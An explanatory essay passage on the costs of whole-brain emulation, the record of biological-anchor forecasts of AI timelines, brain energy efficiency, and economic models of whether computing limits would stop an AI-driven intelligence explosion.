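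Signals in a real brain take time to travel, so Feng and colleagues' simulation can hold a spike back, bundle it with others and still deliver it on time. This made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

They also avoided storing synapses. A random-number generator had drawn the connections, so the program can rerun it from the same starting point whenever a neuron fires and recover them. In a test on under 1% of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But the method works only because the wiring is random and never changes. A person's synapses carry information that no short formula can regenerate, and a brain that learns has to store every change. An emulation of the same size would therefore be considerably harder to run than CerebroSim.

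Neuromorphic chips are a more general solution because they put memory next to the processors. Intel's largest such system, Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It has more neurons than a mouse but only about a thousandth as many synapses as CerebroSim.

### Data as the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. A modeller needs to know how the neurons connect and what each one does, preferably from the same animal, but datasets that combine the two are extremely rare. Nobody has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any brain. Most connectomes also lack information about receptors and ion channels, which affect how a cell responds.

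Mapping a brain means slicing it, imaging every slice and tracing each neuron through the stack. Imaging a mouse brain would take about twenty of the fastest electron microscopes four years. Microscopes of this class cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and maintaining one costs about as much as buying it.

Tracing costs more. Software does most of it, but people have to find and correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or joining two together. A pyramidal cell, one of the hardest types, takes about 40 hours of work, or $400 at $10 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues quote an estimate of upwards of $1 billion for correcting a whole mouse brain. If all 70 million neurons cost $400 each, the total would be $28 billion, so the lower figure is possible only if most cells are much easier or the software improves. Proofreaders have finished only about 2% of the neurons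 in the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

Imaging a human brain at the same resolution would produce 1.2 × 10^21 image points, about 2,400 times as many as a mouse brain. Doing this in four years would take about 48,000 microscopes and cost $24 billion to $480 billion. At two bytes per point, the raw images would fill 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, though compression could reduce them 128-fold. Correcting the reconstructions of 86 billion neurons at $400 each would cost $34 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole.

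These costs matter most for claims about copying particular people soon. Bostrom's posthuman civilisation could presumably afford them, and it may not need to scan anyone, because the people in an ancestor simulation need human brains but don't have to be copies of real individuals. The simulation's builders would still have to know how to generate a working brain, and wiring the right regions together at random does not produce one.

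### Could AI do the mapping?

AI has already made this work cheaper to some extent, and may make it much cheaper still. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and costs around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, partly because software now does most of the tracing. In 2025 researchers announced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways of assembling a neuron's fragments and selects the most plausible. They reported that it lets people correct neurons 84 times as fast. If that held for every kind of neuron, the $28 billion for a mouse would fall to about $330 million, and the $34 trillion for a human to about $410 billion. The result comes from high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still needs checking on other data.

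AI speeds up the tracing much more directly than the imaging, so imaging would become the larger expense for a mouse. Expansion microscopy may be the best hope for lowering that expense. It swells brain tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can also show which molecules are present. A recent version collects about 17 million image points a second. The best electron microscopes average 100 to 200 million, but they cost far more.

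Recording living brains is harder to automate, and AI models of the brain need such recordings as training data. Stanford University, for example, plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists as divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a model that only predicts responses is a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate it is.

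The reply is strong for the long run. None of the costs above looks permanent, and a hundredfold reduction in each would bring a human connectome within reach of a large government programme. The reply gives much less support to the idea that brain emulation will start an intelligence explosion, because AI capable of doing most of the neuroscience would already be doing advanced research, and the explosion could then start before anyone copied a brain.

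### Testing whether the detail is enough

A simulation that runs shows how much computing a chosen level of detail requires. CerebroSim shows that LineShine, a 2026 supercomputer, can hold 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion fixed synapses, which was far from obvious twenty years ago. It can't show that simple neurons are enough to reproduce what a brain does, because LineShine would have run the wrong equations just as efficiently.

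To find that out, researchers have to compare models with animals. In ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of larval zebrafish, a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next thirty. The recordings take only one reading per second, too few to show individual spikes. A program could also score well by learning statistical patterns without copying any of the brain's mechanisms. Other neuroscientists have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal has to behave like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. Eon's fly shows the weakness of relying on behaviour, since a capable simulated body can make up for a poor brain model. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and standards of success.

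A model is less likely to pass a test by accident when the test involves intervening on neurons. Shiu and colleagues' most convincing results came from activating or silencing particular neurons in the model and then doing the same in living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues want to extend this approach by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a model can omit without its predictions failing. Nobody can silence chosen neurons one by one throughout a human brain, so most of the evidence about how much detail a human emulation needs will have to come from other animals.

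## What existing AI systems show about the need to copy a brain

Nobody has emulated even a worm, but AI systems that don't copy any particular brain now write large programs and solve open problems in mathematics. For decades, forecasters used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when such machines would arrive. Their record is good evidence of how much we can learn about AI from those estimates.

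### Waiting for hardware to match the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Japan's Earth Simulator was already about four times as fast by 2004, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He was too optimistic even about the hardware, because reaching that speed takes 20 H100 GPUs, each of which costs far more than $1,000. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses both forecasts as examples of a method that keeps failing.

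By 2009 Moravec expected to wait another 20 or 30 years. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, attributes this to his belief that hardware costs were falling more slowly, but knew of no evidence for that belief.

Moravec had also looked for support in chess. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he noted that machines reached world-champion level with about 1/30 of the computing power he had estimated for a human. He thought it plausible that the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so Moravec could have explained almost any ratio this way.

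### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to produce a mind, rather than to run one as Moravec and Kurzweil had. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is about "transformative AI", or AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new era. According to Epoch AI, the report treats computing as a key bottleneck. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system, forecast the largest training run that anyone could afford each year, and looked for the year in which that run would be large enough.

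Her simplest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At Carlsmith's central estimate, over about 32 years, that is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra raised the figure to a median of about 10^28. Even then, she gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

At the other extreme is all the computing done by nervous systems since they first evolved. If the animals alive at any one time perform about 10^25 FLOP/s between them, the total is

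10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Three other anchors assume that engineers train a network about as large as a brain, using 2020 methods. The total computing required is the number of training examples multiplied by the computing for each one. Yudkowsky describes the plan as ten trillion rounds of training on a model with 300 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each example lasts one second and the network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If the system has to act for a year before anyone can tell whether it did well, training takes about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. The remaining anchor uses the size of the human genome to set the number of parameters.

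The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that combining all six anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The argument from evolution

The evolution anchor develops an older argument, made by both Moravec and Chalmers, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because evolution did so without understanding anything. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions. One is only that the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it. The other is that people could solve it by rerunning evolution on a fast enough computer.

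To estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years in one year means running these neurons a billion times faster than real time, so the computer needs 10^34 times the FLOP/s required for one neuron. They put that requirement at about 1 FLOP/s for models that lump neurons together and up to 10^10 for detailed compartment models. The total should therefore be 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but they give 10^31 to 10^44, so the low end seems to be a slip. At 10^34 FLOP/s, a year's run takes 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

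Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of computing progress at the pace of the time would not be enough to simulate evolution. But engineers could skip much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits like immune systems, and it often selected against larger brains because they use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom would not guess whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would cut 10^41 FLOP to 10^16, which an H100 can do in ten seconds. A reduction of five would leave 10^36, far beyond any existing computer. This range is too wide for the calculation to be used to predict dates.

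Both versions of the argument also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation that arose would find that evolution had produced it. We would therefore make the same observation whether intelligence was easy or almost impossible to evolve, an effect that Shulman and Bostrom call observation selection.

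How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class evolved, however rare the class is, so you can't infer from your own evolution how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence were easy to evolve, so under this assumption it almost certainly is easy.

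That is a strong conclusion about biology to draw from the fact that we exist. The Self-Indication Assumption also greatly strengthens the case that we are simulated, because simulated people could be so numerous that even a small initial probability becomes near certainty. Anyone who uses the assumption to defend the evolutionary argument has to accept this consequence too.

There is some biological evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own line of descent, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that it evolved in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. So getting from a primitive nervous system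 to a fairly clever animal is probably not very hard. The origin of the nervous system, which happened only once, could still have taken extraordinary luck, or the last step to human intelligence could have.

The timing of evolution gives further evidence. The economist Robin Hanson compares it to picking several locks by trial and error within an hour. Among the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million both open within a fraction of an hour, and the time left over is typically about as long as one of these hard locks took. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests that the evolution of intelligence required only a few very improbable steps. If it had required seven, only 21% of planets like ours that produced intelligence would have done so this early. Under the same model, it is unlikely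 that more than one such step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

AI now provides evidence free of this selection effect. Our existence depended on evolution producing intelligence but not on engineers reproducing it, so each ability they reproduce is evidence that the ability isn't astronomically hard to find.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objects to all these forecasts because, he argues, brains and AI systems use computing in completely different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks predicting it from the brain's operations per second makes no more sense.

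He argued that the date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Only the hardware supply can be usefully graphed. The hardware requirement falls because knowledge mostly accumulates, so a forecast that assumes a crude method will predict too late a date. He thought the evolution estimate was predictably far too high.

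Yudkowsky was also confident that a machine could match a person with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do nearly everything in parallel. A fast chip can do parallel work one step at a time, but slow parallel hardware often can't reproduce a long sequence of fast steps.

Cotra's model did allow for better methods by assuming that the computing needed for a fixed task would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that this assumption would have failed badly in the past. It implies that methods from 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing. He thought this was plainly false, because new methods had made things possible that the old ones could hardly do at all.

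Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method could still narrow the range of plausible dates. The anchors are better suited to setting bounds than to pinpointing a date, because any way of building AI that would work with a given amount of computing sets an upper limit on the amount needed. But the evolution anchor is incomplete as an upper limit, because it counts the computing done by animals' brains and leaves out the world in which they evolved.

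### The anchors compared with what happened

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that Cotra's forecast was roughly right about spending and the price of hardware, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Computing power and algorithms together improved 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 1.5 million instead of 2,200.

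Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image classification task, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

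The choice of anchor mattered much less. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and Alexander says that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He puts the total gap at about 12 orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

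Alexander concludes that Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and would come mainly from computing, while Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. He sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected to make the calculations irrelevant. His conclusion seems fair, but the corrected forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky had warned that someone looking back can always find a trend that fits, and Crox chose his inputs after seeing five years of results.

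Training runs have passed some of the anchors. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times estimates that training took 1.8 × 10^19 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These are outside estimates because leading companies don't publish the figures, as Ritchie (2026) complains in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. The table treats a calculation as one FLOP and adds GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020.

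| Training run or anchor | FLOP | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 1/50 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10^23 | 1/10,000 |
| A lifetime of brain activity | 10^24 | 1/1,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 10^27 | 1 |
| Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 10 times |
| Brain-sized network, year-long examples | 3 × 10^35 | 300 million times |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 100 trillion times |

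Training Astra therefore took as much computing as a thousand brains do in 32 years. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain, it took between ten and 100,000 of these 32-year lifetimes. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the evolution anchor, point out that Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since, Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above even the adjusted lifetime anchor, but 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

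### Running costs and current abilities

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as a fully capable AI engineer that costs under $6 an hour. Storing the synapses of one simulated human brain would take at least 12,500 H100s, which together use 8,750 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour. Six dollars would pay for that only if electricity cost less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Unless OpenAI sells the service at an enormous loss, running Astra for a customer takes far less hardware than simulating a brain.

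Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much more than its computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. FLOP/s alone can therefore understate growth in the number of AI workers, just as they understate the hardware needed for a brain simulation.

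The evaluation organisation METR measures what models can do by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed them doubling about every four months, and in 2026 Alexander wrote that they were about to reach one day. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

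METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend using different ways of handling uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

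Everyday work is harder than the tests. METR says in its explanation, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 amounts to about 20 months of progress, though Naam reports that the gap is growing.

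Models are weaker still at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

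Astra did extremely well in those fields. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Latent.Space found that it could deploy and debug entire systems in one attempt, and keep a single piece of work coherent over billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI said that Astra probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI defines this as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. METR's results on judgement are a reason to doubt that Astra fully meets that definition.

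Machines have exceeded nearly all people at some of the most demanding intellectual work without using a connectome, a model of a synapse or a brain scan. Superintelligence therefore doesn't depend on whole-brain emulation, and the obstacles to emulation don't by themselves limit it. Computing power in general might limit it, because these systems became capable largely through a huge increase in computing power. They still relied on human brains indirectly, because they learned from text that billions of people had produced.

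### How efficient is the brain?

If the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency, machines can't do its work on much less power. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. That limit, known as the Landauer limit, allows about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second on the brain's 20 watts. His ratio would follow if the brain did about 10^16 useful operations a second and each required one erasure.

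Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that this is the wrong comparison. A reliable switch needs far more energy than the Landauer limit, a synapse handles a graded signal worth several bits, and any large computer uses much of its energy to move signals along wires. He therefore concluded that the brain is close to the maximum energy efficiency of conventional, irreversible hardware. Critics replied that physics doesn't require moving signals to use this much energy, since optical links and superconductors can carry them with much less loss.

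Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. If that is right, the brain, which runs on 20 watts, does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 36 times as many as an H100. Under the limits that Ho and colleagues calculated, the best possible conventional chip would be about 6 times as efficient as the brain at 16-bit precision and 94 times as efficient at 4-bit precision, so Cannell would be roughly right about conventional chips. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, chips could eventually be thousands of times more efficient than the brain, and if it takes 10^17, they could at best match it. Most of the disagreement about hardware therefore comes from uncertainty about what the brain computes.

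The answer affects how many minds a given power supply could run. It matters much less for whether a machine can be more intelligent than a person, because a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. Even if neurons are efficient, the brain's way of thinking may not be, and a better method could need fewer operations on the same hardware.

### Learning from little data

People still seem to learn language from far fewer words than AI systems do. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day takes in about 365 million by the age of 20, while leading models train on many trillions. This may be partly because evolution has built in some of what a model has to learn from text. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so people can't inherit anything like a trained model's parameters.

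Counting words may also exaggerate the difference. At Bostrom's upper figure for the senses, 10^8 bits per second, a person takes in up to 10^17 bits in 32 years, hundreds of times as much as ten trillion words of text. Much of that input is repetitive, though, and people born blind learn to speak and reason well without vision, which supplies the largest part of it.

Trained models can learn some new things quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. It is less clear how well this ability carries over to research where each experiment takes months and nobody can generate more data on demand. If brains have a much better way of learning from scarce data, copying that method could still be valuable, even without copying a whole brain.

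### Whether these systems have experiences

Solving a mathematical problem doesn't show that a system is conscious. Talking convincingly about feelings doesn't either, because models learn to write from text in which people describe their feelings. Bostrom's assumption about consciousness covers only detailed copies of brains, so it doesn't imply that other AI systems are conscious or that they aren't.

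The simulation argument requires simulated people to be conscious, whereas an intelligence explosion could happen without conscious machines. Simulators could fill a world with AI characters that need little computing, but these would add to the number of observers only if they had experiences. The modest computing needs of current AI are therefore no reason to lower Bostrom's estimate of the computing needed for a conscious person, unless such systems can be conscious. If they can, digital minds could need far less computing than any brain emulation, and there could be correspondingly more of them.

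## Economic and laboratory evidence on computing power as a limit to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems that do research in very large numbers or at very high speed. A company that has trained one such system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Better algorithms would let it run more copies on the same chips, and those copies could find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or stalls depends partly on how much computing power the research itself uses.

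### From a training run to a workforce

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and when training ends the chips are free for other work. Suppose a cluster can perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is about the total that outside estimates give for training GPT-6 Astra. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so its speed is

10^27 FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s

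If each AI researcher needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a brain, the cluster can run about 120,000 of them. If each needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the roadmap's figure for a spiking model of the brain, it can run about 120. A company with 1,000 human researchers would increase its research workforce 121-fold in the first case and by 12% in the second. Neither number is a forecast, because AI systems don't have to use as much computing as a brain.

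Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as

A × K_inf ÷ c

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K_inf is the computing set aside for running AI researchers, and c is the computing that one copy takes at the start. Doubling A doubles the number of copies with no new hardware. Economists and AI researchers call the resulting feedback a software-only intelligence explosion.

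### Experiments need chips too

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train models with it and compare the results, which takes computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the sceptic's case before arguing against it. The sceptic argues that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, but once they had made the best use of the chips, adding more researchers would achieve nothing. Progress would then slow, because later ideas are harder to find and take more experiments.

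Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on computing. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, each input limits how far more of the other can raise Y. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α).

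Suppose α is one half and K, L and Y are measured relative to their starting levels, so that all three begin at 1. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed while L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a limit of (1/2)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, so progress can never exceed twice its starting pace. An elasticity of about 0.83 makes ρ equal to −0.2, and the maximum is 2^5, or 32 times the starting pace.

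| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the pace rises 1.8-fold in the slowest case and 3.2-fold in the fastest, a gap that would be hard to measure in a real company. With 100,000 times the labour, the fastest case is about 160 times as fast as the slowest.

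The maximum also depends on the weight given to computing. Lowering that weight from a half to a quarter raises the maximum from 2 to 4 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 32 to 1,024 at 0.83. The weight reflects how much a little more computing would help now compared with a little more labour. A company with plenty of chips but too few researchers would therefore have much more to gain from automation than the table suggests.

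The table also leaves out an opposing effect: a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Suppose the company with 1,000 human researchers had been using its whole cluster for experiments. If each AI researcher needs 10^15 FLOP/s and the elasticity is 0.5, giving half the chips to AI researchers barely changes the pace of progress. The best share is about 8%, which raises the pace 1.7-fold. At an elasticity of 0.83, the best share is about 30%, for a 3.5-fold gain, and at 1 it is about half, for a 5.5-fold gain. If each AI researcher needs 10^18 FLOP/s, moving any chips away from experiments slows progress, whatever the elasticity.

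### Estimates of the elasticity

Epoch AI has used the production function to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stop. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. It said that an elasticity this low would stop the explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other industries correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87. It argues that the true value for AI research is probably higher, for several reasons:

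- The studies usually cover a period in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
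- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in weeks.
- Researchers may be able to improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as better use of existing models. Computing limits progress only if it limits all of these routes.

The first of these weakens the case for any particular elasticity, but the others favour a higher one. Forethought also considers the low maximum speeds implausible in themselves. It thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could probably speed up today's progress at least tenfold, and it finds even a maximum of 30 times rather low. These judgements draw on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, and sceptics could reject them. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and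 1.

It suggests that computing would make little difference within this range until labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high. With a thousandfold increase in labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a pace 10 times the starting level, compared with 32 times at an elasticity of 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of one firm in one year. Their method assumes that firms keep costs down by using more of whatever becomes relatively cheap. If wages double compared with the price of computing, a firm will use more computing per employee, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

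ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research computing and employees was 2.58, so when the wage doubles relative to the price of computing, firms use about six times as much computing per employee. On this evidence, labour can easily replace computing, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

They then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models. Computing became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose, and did so faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the firm could also run more large experiments.

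The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research computing for most of the firms and years. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Research computing in their data is therefore training computing divided by three, and the number of large experiments never changes. Because the second version also includes training computing as an explanatory variable, its elasticity depends only on how headcount moved with prices, and its close fit to the data is unsurprising. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

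The first version has better data, but firms may have bought more computing partly because they had found that larger models worked better, not only because computing was getting cheaper. If so, its estimate of 2.58 overstates how readily labour and computing replace each other.

Some historical evidence counts against the very low estimate. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that researchers can run has fallen over the past ten years. Progress should have slowed if it depended strictly on such experiments, but it has not. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version does not include this gain, because the improvements make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion.

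More recent models make finer distinctions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, computing for experiments, computing for running AI researchers and computing for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on labour. In its model, better technology lets AI systems do more research per unit of computing and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters separately because a million copies of a system that can't do a task still have to wait for a person to do it. The model leaves out experiments and training as limits, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion.

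### Returns to research effort

Even with unlimited chips, an explosion requires discoveries to come fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort from the production function, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to achieve than the last. With computing fixed and AI researchers doing the work, progress accelerates without limit under these conditions:

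- If the elasticity is above 1, φ + λ must be greater than 1.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be greater than 1, where γ is the weight on computing.
- If the elasticity is below 1, φ must be greater than 1.

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and the elasticity is above 1. The sum is 1.2, so once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of A makes growth about 15% faster and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, the sum is 0.85 and progress slows down.

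With an elasticity below 1, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion if φ were above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But the model counts only acceleration that never ends as an explosion. It would exclude a temporary increase to 20 or 30 times the present pace, though people living through it might see little difference.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof for such a striking claim. He objects that good ideas become harder to find, and he expects bottlenecks. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, since in many fields exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement. This doubt challenges Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

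The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research became much less productive, but the returns were still high enough for an explosion in the model above, where the threshold is one doubling of output for each doubling of research effort. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

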